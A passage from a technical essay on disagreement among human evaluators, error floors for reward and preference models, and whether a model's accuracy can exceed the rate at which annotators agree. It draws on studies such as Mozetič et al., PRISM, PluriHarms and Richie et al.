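To compare the two kinds of disagreement, researchers need repeat labels from the same people and from different people on the same task. There is a simple relation between the resulting rates. Suppose evaluator i gives label k to an item with probability p_ik, and p̄_k is the average of this probability over the pool. If all verdicts are independent, then for that item

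$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_k p_{ik}^2\Big]}_{\text{retest agreement}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2}}_{\text{agreement rate}} = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_i(p_{ik})$$

The right-hand side is the variance between evaluators, which can't be negative, so retest agreement is at least as high as the agreement rate. The gap between them grows with the stable differences between evaluators.

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) collected the data for such a comparison in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. Their annotators labelled 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers had about 15% of the tweets labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. For English, this gave 3,392 tweets with two labels from one annotator and 12,214 with labels from two annotators.

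| Language | Same annotator twice | Two annotators | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.2% | 67.5% | 67% |
| Slovenian | 70.8% | 59.7% | 72% |
| Polish | 81.1% | 61.4% | 49% |
| German | 81.4% | 49.7% | 37% |
| Spanish | 57.6% | 45.1% | 77% |

The last column divides the first rate of disagreement by the second. Two English annotators disagreed with each other on 32.5% of tweets, and a single annotator disagreed with their own earlier label on 21.8%, about two thirds as often. Most of the disagreement between English annotators would probably have remained even if they had shared the same standards. The shares are rough because the two rates come from different tweets and a different mix of annotators.

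Stable differences between evaluators mattered more in the German data, where two people labelled over 90% of the tweets and evidently applied different standards. In the Spanish data, one person labelled over 95% of the tweets and was so inconsistent that Krippendorff's alpha between their first and second labels was only 0.24. Mozetič and colleagues conclude that the effort spent on labelling a quarter of a million Spanish tweets was largely wasted.

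Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Two English annotators gave the same tweet opposite labels, one positive and one negative, only 3.4% of the time. These cases made up about a tenth of their disagreements, and in the rest one of them had chosen "neutral".

### Verdicts without a settled preference

A person who gives different answers on two occasions may have had no settled view to begin with. Survey researchers have worried about this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, often correlated only weakly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that the same problem affects the feedback used to train language models. They sort evaluators' responses into four types, illustrated here with scores that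 individual PRISM users gave to the same exchange on different occasions:

| Type | Where the response comes from | Example from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The evaluator has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The evaluator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
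| Measurement artifact | The evaluator misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The evaluator holds a real view, though it may not be fully formed | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The error floor is calculated the same way for every type, since a label probability near one half adds the same amount of error whatever its cause. But the type affects how far the floor can be lowered. If an evaluator has no preference about a greeting, no information about the item will make the score predictable. If the score depends on the wording or on which answer came first, a predictor that sees them can learn some of the effect.

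Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common these contradictions are in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers searched each dataset for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, and found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%).

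But similar items can deserve different scores. The prompt was identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but only 65 pairs also had the same answer. In the other 71, the user was scoring a different answer, so a different score isn't necessarily inconsistent. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers sorted these into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference.

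Those 44 contradictions are much better evidence, but they don't provide a retest rate, because the paper doesn't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores. The sorting also relies on the researchers' reading of the text. They classified all 18 contradictions about generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. A user might still have had a reason. PRISM users often scored several models' answers side by side, so the same greeting could have scored low next to a better one and high next to a worse one.

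PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the analysis uses seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, 7.9% of paired ratings put the prompt that the researcher considered less harmful more than 15 points higher. Together, these inconsistencies make up 11.6% of the 673 paired ratings. This is a fairer estimate than 36%, which counts every large difference, including about 106 cases in which the annotator gave a clearly higher rating to the prompt that the researcher also considered more harmful.

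Even the "equivalent" pairs differ in ways that could reasonably change a rating. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators as a group also rated the first request about 15 points more harmful, and many of them may have read it as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering. The pair about finding weaknesses in an app is better evidence of inconsistency. Its average ratings were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. If the wording had changed the meaning for most people, the averages should have differed too.

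Independent evidence also suggests that embedding similarity is a weak test of equivalence. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had annotators rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with the annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning. The study compared answers instead of prompts and used a different embedding model, so it bears only indirectly on the PRISM and PluriHarms results.

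### Does filtering out inconsistent evaluators help?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They used another measure of inconsistency for this result. For each annotator, they took all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of the annotator's ratings by the variance expected for a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings within a theme are about as scattered as their ratings across themes.

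However, a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an evaluator is inconsistent. Suppose Ruth rates a cautious question about self-injury 10 and a request for detailed instructions 95, while Omar rates everything on the subject 95. Ruth's ratings have a high variance because she distinguishes between the prompts, but a filter based on this ratio would remove her and keep Omar, whose ratings have no variance.

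It would also make the remaining pool stricter, which matches the finding that annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The data fit equally well if the ratio partly measures how strict someone is, in which case the filter gives more weight to stricter annotators' opinions.

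An appendix describes a simulation in which five annotators judge each prompt. Drawing the five only from the low-ratio half, rather than from all annotators, changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. Drawing from a random half would presumably change some verdicts too, since the majority among five people can easily change in a close case, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. It also doesn't give the number of prompts in the simulation, which makes the 18.6% hard to check. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

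### What raises consistency

A clear difference in quality probably improves evaluators' consistency most. The retest after three days, the Twitter labels and Meta's comparisons all support this, although the retest is weak evidence on its own.

More precise instructions should also make evaluators more consistent, but they can do so by changing what evaluators are asked to judge. In the February example, the company's new guidelines lowered η(x) from 0.7 to 0.2, which raised the chance that two random evaluators would agree from 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% to 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%. The evaluators may like friendly answers as much as before but have been told not to reward them. If the product's users also like friendly answers, the new labels are easier to predict but less informative about what users want. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete criteria with examples, and separate questions about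 accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of one about overall quality, but they didn't test how much this improves consistency.

The evidence on whether experts are more consistent is mixed. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with contractors. Sifar and Srivastava cite studies that found a kappa of only about 0.4 among radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and a retest kappa of 0.47 for diagnoses based on DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. These experts were judging difficult cases, so it wouldn't be fair to compare them with lay evaluators judging easier material.

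Careful selection may make evaluators more consistent with themselves without making them agree much more with one another. Mozetič and colleagues selected annotators more carefully for some specialised datasets, including tweets about companies in the Dow Jones index. On the Dow Jones tweets, annotators repeated their own label 92.9% of the time, but two annotators agreed on only 74.9% of tweets. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, since about two thirds of these tweets were labelled neutral. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.44.

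### What retests miss

A retest is meant to collect two independent verdicts, but an evaluator who remembers the first one may just repeat it. If this happens on a share m of the items, and the true retest agreement is A, the observed rate is

$$A_{\text{observed}} = m + (1-m)A$$

If the true rate were 68%, remembering a quarter of the items would raise the observed rate to 76%. Participants in the three-day retest judged answers to questions they had written themselves. These are probably easier to remember than a stranger's questions, so the 68% may be too high. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between repeats and, where possible, using separate sessions. Longer gaps weaken memory but also give evaluators' standards more time to change.

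They also suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per evaluator. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank competent evaluators. If a person's true retest agreement is 80%, the standard error with 20 items is about 9 percentage points, so an observed rate of 70% or 90% would be unsurprising.

A larger retest wouldn't reveal a shared mistake. If everyone in the pool shared the leap-year misconception, retest agreement and the agreement rate on the February item would both be 100%, and every verdict on that item would be wrong. Retesting would also miss an evaluator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader. Developers can catch factual mistakes by including questions with known answers, but to find misread instructions they may have to ask evaluators how they understood them.

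## Can a model agree with evaluators more than they agree with each other?

A model can agree with evaluators more than they agree with each other because it can give the more likely label every time, while a second evaluator sometimes gives the less likely one. In the February item, 70% of the pool would choose "29", so two randomly chosen evaluators agree 58% of the time. A model that always predicts "29" matches a randomly chosen evaluator 70% of the time.

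Under fairly mild conditions, the highest accuracy a model can reach is at least the rate at which evaluators agree with each other, though researchers have often assumed that a model's accuracy can't exceed that rate. The agreement rate also implies an upper limit on this maximum, so the rate alone, which many studies already report, is enough to place the maximum within a range.

### From an agreement rate to a range

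Let m be the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is the best predictor's error on an item. Two evaluators disagree when one gives label 1 and the other gives label 0. This can happen in two ways, so the disagreement rate over the whole dataset is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[2\eta(1-\eta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[2m(1-m)\big]$$

Since m is never above one half, 2(1 − m) is at least 1. So two evaluators disagree on every item at least as often as the best predictor is wrong, and the error floor L* can't exceed D. L* equals D only if the evaluators are unanimous or evenly split on every item.

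The other limit comes from the shape of 2m(1 − m), which rises more and more slowly as m increases. For a given average m, disagreement is greatest when m is the same on every item, so D can't exceed 2L*(1 − L*). Solving for L* gives

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} \;\le\; L^* \;\le\; D$$

The inequality comes from Cover and Hart's *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967). The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new item the label of the most similar item in the training set. With unlimited data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second evaluator's judgement of the new item. The rule's error rate is then D, which is at most twice the error floor.

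In the three-group example, D is 0.26, so the ceiling must lie between 74% and 84.6%. It is 80%. It would be 84.6% if the majority were the same size on every item, and 74% if the evaluators split evenly on 52% of the items and were unanimous on the rest.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
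| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of summary comparisons. If these researchers are typical of a larger pool, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting one researcher's choice is between 73% and 83.9%, ignoring the 4-point margin of error on the 73%. A reward model that predicts their labels with 78% accuracy could therefore be about 6 points below this ceiling or above it.

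When chance agreement is 50% and two evaluators have a Cohen's kappa of κ with each other, the best predictor's kappa with one of them lies between κ and √κ. If the evaluators' kappa is 0.49, for example, the best predictor's could be as high as 0.7.

### When the range applies

The formula above is for two labels. With K labels, the disagreement rate can't exceed L*(2 − L*·K/(K − 1)). This changes the range slightly, but its lower end is still the agreement rate.

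The formula also assumes that each verdict comes from an evaluator drawn at random from the same pool. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate compares researchers with crowdworkers, who may have different standards. In the extreme case, each group could be unanimous while the two groups disagreed on 37% of the items. A model could then predict either group perfectly, although the formula would cap its accuracy at 75.5%. The lower limit still holds, because a researcher's verdict already predicts a crowdworker's 63% of the time, and the best predictor can't do worse.

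Finally, the verdicts must be independent given the item as the predictor sees it. Suppose again that half of the questions are about February 1900 and half are about February 1901. Two evaluators agree on 58% of the 1900 questions and 90.5% of the 1901 questions, or 74.3% overall. But a predictor that sees only the answers "28" and "29" has a ceiling of 62.5%. The evaluators agree with each other more often than this because both have read the question. Evaluators who discuss their verdicts or copy each other's can also agree more often than the ceiling.

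### The belief that agreement is an upper limit

The main hypothesis of Mozetič and colleagues' Twitter study was that agreement between annotators would limit how well a classifier could perform. They trained classifiers on growing numbers of tweets, then used Krippendorff's alpha to compare each classifier's agreement with the annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets with an alpha of 0.536, just below the annotators' 0.571. The Slovenian classifier peaked at 0.459, just below the annotators' 0.485.

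Other results in the same study contradict the idea that agreement between annotators limits a classifier. The Bulgarian classifier reached an alpha of 0.378, above the annotators' 0.367. The German classifier started above the annotators' 0.344 even with little training data. The Polish and Slovenian classifiers also overtook the annotators on another measure, the F1 score. Mozetič and colleagues say that agreement is a poor guide to a task's difficulty when alpha is below 0.4. This might explain the Bulgarian and German results, but not the Polish and Slovenian ones. The classifiers were all fairly simple, so a plateau near human agreement could also reflect the limits of the method.

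Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the belief with simulations. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Two annotators independently gave it label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple model whose form exactly matches how the labels were generated, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

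On average, the model had a kappa of about 0.35 with each annotator, while the annotators had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.67 and 0.58. In theory, with these label probabilities, two annotators should agree on 58.7% of items (kappa 0.17) and the best possible predictor should match 67.5% of labels (kappa 0.35), so the model had practically reached the ceiling.

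The two annotators followed the same rule, so the example applies equally to one person labelling the test items twice. Retest agreement therefore doesn't limit how closely a model can agree with a person either. For example, models of economic choice predicted the answers of the students who chose between gambles better than the students' own earlier answers did.

Richie and colleagues ran a second experiment under conditions less favourable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds for label 1, made them more or less consistent, and let them use a second variable that the model didn't have. They also tried models that chose labels at random in proportion to their estimated probabilities. In 46 of the 54 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other.

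In 27 of those combinations, the model always predicted the label to which it assigned the higher probability, and in only one of them did it agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other. In that combination, the annotators shared the same threshold, were highly consistent, and relied on the hidden variable half as much as on x. The independence condition failed here, as it did when the predictor had no information about which year the question was about. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise between the two annotators that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

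These simple simulations mostly illustrate the mathematics. They don't show how often a real model has enough information to overtake people. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found 20 systems that did, in six papers, on tasks ranging from reading clinical notes to detecting deception. They suggest that the belief in a limit persisted partly because most models used to be far worse than people, and partly because models tend to score higher on datasets with higher agreement. *Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers* also describes the supposed limit as a heuristic that researchers have claimed without proof.

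### People, classifiers and AI judges

Other people's judgements can also serve as a predictor. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked 60 people to sort 1,008 artificial images, choosing between two categories for each. Ten people judged each image. Two people agreed 81.3% of the time, but the majority of the other nine matched a person's choice 85.9% of the time. That is well within the range the formula gives for the ceiling, 81.3% to 89.6%. The researchers had generated the images to make some image classifiers disagree, and the best of 17 other classifiers matched only 73.2% of people's choices.

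In two studies that report both rates, recent AI judges also agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) had 203 travel experts compare pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair. Two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the same kind of pairs and matched the experts' majority on 54.5% to 60.1% of them.

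In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers judged pairs of AI-generated graphic designs on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The published vote counts imply that two designers agreed on about 57.6% of pairs. Six AI judges matched the panel's majority on 50.9% to 53.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The AI judges had an advantage in both comparisons because they were scored against a majority verdict. Their low scores therefore come largely from excess error. One cause in the design study was that they often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the images. The least consistent judge chose the same position in both orders for 87% of pairs.

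Some datasets don't allow this comparison. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgements about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, but only one per question, so agreement between people can't be calculated. The paper reports a reliability of about 0.97 for overall preference, which measures how closely the average popularity of four ad positions matches between random halves of the data. Ai and colleagues rightly say that this is not a ceiling on performance. Averages over hundreds of comparisons can be very stable even when individual judgements are hard to predict.

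The highest possible accuracy must also be at least as high as that of any properly tested model. The best of eight leading AI judges correctly predicted 50.3% of the human verdicts on unlabelled advertisements, where there were three possible answers. A much smaller model trained on the human judgements predicted 55.8%. At least 5 points of each leading judge's error were therefore avoidable, even though nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

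### Correcting a score for noisy experts

Qu and colleagues also built an automated scoring system for itineraries, which matched the experts' majority on 60.3% of pairs. They argue that this figure understates the system's accuracy because the experts were inconsistent, and they correct for the inconsistency with a symmetric-noise model.

The model assumes that each pair of itineraries has one true label out of three, presumably the two itineraries and a tie. An expert reports the true label with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two experts agree if both report the true label or both make the same mistake:

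$$r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2} = 0.717 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.839$$

If the scoring system finds the true label with probability a, it should match an expert's label with probability

$$a\,r + (1-a)\,\frac{1-r}{2} = 0.603 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.689$$

Qu and colleagues conclude that the system reaches 68.9% of true labels, about 82% of what an expert achieves.

The 83.9% ceiling assumes that every pair has the same amount of noise, which gives the highest possible ceiling for a given agreement rate. With three labels, the ceiling could be as low as 71.7%. All three experts agreed on 59.0% of pairs, close to the 59.2% expected under equal noise, but this doesn't show that the noise is equal. Suppose the experts were certain to give the same label on 48% of pairs, equally likely to give either of two labels on 39%, and equally likely to give any of the three on 13%. The two-expert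 and three-expert agreement rates would be about the same as in the real data, but the ceiling would be only 71.7%.

The correction also wrongly assumes the noise level of a single expert, when the system's 60.3% is its score against a majority of three. Under the same noise model, a majority label is correct about 96% of the time. Replacing r with 0.96 in the second equation gives a ≈ 0.62, which is about 74% of a single expert's accuracy. This estimate still assumes that there is a true answer to which holiday is better. If experts just like different holidays, the correction counts their tastes as mistakes.

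### The ceilings for a panel of five

Zhu and colleagues calculate two ceilings from the designers' votes. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1%, and split 3–2 on 46.6%.

They describe their ceiling of 0.741 as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four, which is called a leave-one-out score. The formula takes the larger number of votes on each pair and divides it by five:

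$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 \approx 0.741$$

But this counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority they are supposed to predict. On a 3–2 split, removing one of the three majority voters leaves a 2–2 tie, and removing one of the two minority voters leaves a 3–1 majority against them. Counting ties as half right, the true leave-one-out score on these pairs is 0.3, not 0.6. The overall score falls to

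$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 \approx 0.60$$

Including a person's own vote changes the score less when the panel is larger. In the image study, Reznik and colleagues calculated the score both ways, and including the vote raised it only from 85.9% to 88.1%.

The 0.741 is a valid ceiling for predicting the individual votes in this dataset. A predictor that makes one guess per pair does best by always guessing the majority, which matches 74.1% of the votes. That ceiling is too high for new votes from similar designers, because with only five votes per pair the majority is partly luck. If the designers are interchangeable, the agreement rate of 57.6% puts the ceiling for predicting one new designer between 57.6% and 69.5%.

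Their other ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a perfect predictor gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs:

$$0.173 + 0.361 + 0.5 \times 0.466 \approx 0.767$$

A simple test shows that neither number is a reliable ceiling. If five people tossed coins, their votes would be unanimous on 6.25% of pairs, split 4–1 on 31.25%, and split 3–2 on 62.5%. Both formulas would give a ceiling of 0.6875, although nobody can predict coin tosses more than half the time. (Zhu and colleagues give 0.625 as the average majority share for random voters, but that is the proportion of 3–2 splits.)

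The formulas can also give results that are too low. Suppose every pair had one image that each designer would choose with probability 0.695. A panel of five would then be unanimous on 16.5% of pairs, split 4–1 on 38.6% and split 3–2 on 44.9%, close to the real votes. The best predictor would match 83% of the panel's majority verdicts, because even a 3–2 majority would choose the favoured image 69.5% of the time.

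Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' votes, and it reached an accuracy of 0.611. This is roughly level with an individual designer's true leave-one-out score of 0.60, although it seems well short of a designer when compared with 0.741. The two targets differ slightly, because the model is scored against the majority of five voters and each designer against the majority of the other four.

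### When a score is too good

Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 0.78 on their data very likely means that test labels leaked into training or that the target is wrong. In the hypothetical case above, a model could score 0.83 without either problem, so researchers who applied this threshold could reject a good result.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) recommends simulating human judgements to find the highest score a dataset can support, and warns that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise. It concludes that researchers have exhausted a common dataset for detecting controversial topics. The warning is sound if the simulation represents the best possible predictor, but a model can beat a simulation of one inconsistent person just by being consistent, without learning noise.

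A score above human agreement but below the upper limit therefore needs no special explanation. A score clearly above the upper limit does, and the three-group dataset, with its ceiling of 80%, shows several ways it can happen:

- **Leaked labels.** A model that makes the best guess on every item but has memorised 10% of the test labels would score 82%. It would get those items right even where the evaluator slipped.
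- **Overfitting to the test set.** Suppose a developer tests 20 models on the same 500 comparisons and reports the best. If each has a true accuracy of 77% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 80.5% on average.
- **A different ceiling.** Against the majority of five evaluators the ceiling is 86.8%, and it may also be above 80% if the test set leaves out close comparisons or the model knows who the evaluator is.

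A model can also score above the ceiling by chance, especially on a small test set. With 500 comparisons, the score of a model whose true accuracy is at the 80% ceiling has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a single score of 82% is weak evidence that a model exceeds the ceiling.

Having new evaluators judge the same items can help distinguish these cases. The model with memorised labels should fall to about 80%, and the best-scoring of the 20 models to about 77%, because neither can predict the new evaluators' mistakes and disagreements. A model that scored 86.8% against majority verdicts should score about the same against the majority verdicts of a new panel.

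## How can the error floor be estimated from a few labels per item?

The floor is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), so we could calculate it exactly if we knew the label probability η(x) for every item. But real datasets contain only a few votes per item, and treating the vote shares as the true probabilities makes the estimate too low. Soft labels from other sources, such as a model's own probabilities, can make it too high.

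### The direct estimator

Ishida and colleagues proposed the simplest method, which is to put the soft label η̂ in place of η and average over the n items:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{\hat\eta_i,\,1-\hat\eta_i\}$$

When there are two possible labels, the error floor can be estimated by averaging the less common label's share of the votes across items. An item with a 4–1 vote contributes 0.2. The method needs no trained model and no access to the items, so a company could estimate the floor without sharing its users' conversations. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with 1,000 items it has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.1 percentage points of the floor. Jeong and colleagues extended the method to more than two possible labels by averaging one minus the largest share.

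Vote shares from small panels aren't exact, though. Suppose the pool splits evenly on an item, so that the lowest possible error is 0.5. Three evaluators vote 3–0 a quarter of the time, which contributes 0, and 2–1 the rest of the time, which contributes one third. Five evaluators vote 5–0 with probability 1/16, 4–1 with probability 5/16 and 3–2 with probability 10/16. The expected contributions are

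$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac1{16}\cdot 0+\tfrac5{16}\cdot 0.2+\tfrac{10}{16}\cdot 0.4 = 0.3125$$

These errors don't cancel out over many items. A chance majority lowers the smaller share whichever side it favours, so the estimate for an evenly split item can never be too high.

For the three-group dataset from the earlier worked example, the expected estimates are:

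| Votes per item | Clear (η = 0.95) | Leaning (η = 0.75) | Even (η = 0.50) | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 17.4% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 44.4% | 18.9% |
| True floor | 5% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Underestimating the floor makes a model seem further from it than it is. The reward model with 77% accuracy has an error of 23%, only 3 points above the true floor. If the floor were estimated from three votes per item, the gap would seem to be 10 points, and the developers might spend months trying to reduce error that no model could remove.

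With two or three votes per item, the expected estimate is exactly half the rate at which two evaluators disagree. This is always below the lower limit on the floor given by the agreement rate, which is 15.4% here. Adding a third vote, or any later odd-numbered vote, makes the estimate less variable but doesn't change its expected value. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proves that its own measure of ambiguity is also too low when calculated from vote shares, but that every additional label reduces the bias.

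### How quickly more votes help

Ushio and colleagues showed that the bias depends on how close an item is to an even split. With m votes, the estimate for an item is too low by at most

$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{|2\eta-1|}\cdot\frac1m,\;\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}$$

The first limit applies to clear-cut items and halves when the number of votes doubles. Near an even split, the first limit becomes very large and the second applies instead, so halving the limit requires four times as many votes. In the table, fifty votes practically remove the bias on leaning items but still leave 5.6 points of bias on even ones.

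In simulations with two partly overlapping groups of items, the bias fell almost in proportion to 1/m. When the groups overlapped completely, so that every item was an even split, the bias fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m. Partly overlapping groups also contain some near-even items, but as each item gets more votes, the bias stays large only for items closer and closer to an even split, and there are fewer of those.

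Ushio and colleagues illustrate the improvement on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, which have about 50 votes each, with the labels reduced to animal and non-animal. The earlier bound on the bias, by Ishida and colleagues, was 0.557, which is uninformative because the error floor can't exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276.

That figure depends on an upper limit for the floor, which Ushio and colleagues set at 0.05%, the error of an image classifier called Vision Transformer on the original CIFAR-10 labels. But the votes come from CIFAR-10H, and the floor estimated from them is higher than 0.05%, even though the estimator tends to underestimate it. If the CIFAR-10H floor were 1%, the same formula would allow a bias of up to 1.4 points.

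The bound is weaker still for preference data. For a dataset on which the best model has a 23% error, the bound allows a bias of 12.6 points even with 50 votes per item. The actual bias in the three-group example is 1.1 points, so the estimator can be much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

### Why calibrated soft labels can mislead

A developer with one vote per item might take soft labels from another source, such as an AI judge's stated probabilities. The usual check is whether these labels are calibrated. For example, evaluators should give label 1 to 70% of the items with a soft label of 0.7.

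Ushio and colleagues show that the direct estimator can be wrong even when the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Suppose evaluators agree on every item, labelling half of the items 1 and the other half 0, so the floor is zero. A predictor that reports 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated, because half of all verdicts are 1, but the direct estimator would give a floor of 50%.

The same problem affects a reward model's own probabilities. If a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.8, its guess is wrong on 20% of such items, and the estimator records 0.2 for each. The estimated floor is the average of these values over the dataset, which equals the model's own error rate. Every calibrated model would therefore appear to have reached the floor, however little it had learned. Real models are often overconfident, which lowers the estimate. In most of Ishida and colleagues'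 simulations, the probabilities from a neural network trained on single labels gave a floor that was too low.

Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which uses the order of the soft labels but not their values. It sorts the items by soft label, takes one human label for each, and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the human labels in squared error. Suppose an AI judge gives five items probabilities of 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the human labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second human label is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5. The new soft labels are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the direct estimator uses these instead of the originals.

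The estimate approaches the true floor as the number of items grows if two conditions hold. The human verdicts must come from the labelling process whose floor the developer wants to know, and the original soft labels must rank the items correctly from the lowest η(x) to the highest. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the main error term takes eight times as many items. Random noise in the ranking adds further error.

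The second requirement is hard to meet with an AI judge. A judge that applied the leap-year rule correctly would rank the February 1900 item near the bottom, although 70% of evaluators choose "29". Isotonic calibration can't move the item past its neighbours, so it would average the item's verdicts with those of items that evaluators treat quite differently. This tends to make the estimated floor too high.

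Nobody knows the true floor of a real dataset, so Ushio and colleagues tested the methods with FeeBee. This framework replaces a known share ρ of the labels with coin flips, which changes the floor from L* to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)L*, and penalises estimates outside the possible range. Isotonic calibration did well on most datasets, as did Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the soft labels. The test is strict when the best model has a tiny error, as on CIFAR-10, because the possible range is then narrow. On preference data, even good models are often wrong, so the range is wide and a poor estimator could pass.

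Two other papers adapt these methods to different measures of error. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) covers balanced error, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) covers measures that weight some mistakes more heavily than others.

Ishida and colleagues estimated an error floor for ICLR, a machine learning conference, by calibrating reviewers' average scores for submitted papers against the final decisions. The estimates ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. This is roughly the error of someone who predicts the decisions from the average score alone, and a predictor that also used the text of the reviews might do better. Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the exercise with more years, describe the floor as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts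 a bad one. That misreads the floor, because the labels are the conference's decisions, which may themselves be wrong.

### When the votes come from a different task

In the CIFAR-10H example, a Vision Transformer's error on the original labels was lower than the floor estimated from votes on the shrunken pictures. Ishida and colleagues found this for all four ways they divided the ten kinds of picture into two groups.

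They first suspected that the classifier had overfitted the test set. They tried a version of the test set that left out pictures also found in the training data, and then a new test set. The error rose, especially on the new pictures, but stayed below the supposed floor. When they scored the same classifier against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error was equal to the floor or slightly above it, so the difference in labels explained the discrepancy.

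Preference data can have the same problem. In PRISM, the user who asked the question also chooses between two answers. If a developer paid contractors for five votes on each of the same pairs, those votes would give the floor for predicting contractors. The floor for predicting users could be higher or lower, because users know what they wanted to find out. Isotonic calibration against the users' own choices could correct the difference, but only if contractors and users rank the comparisons in roughly the same order.

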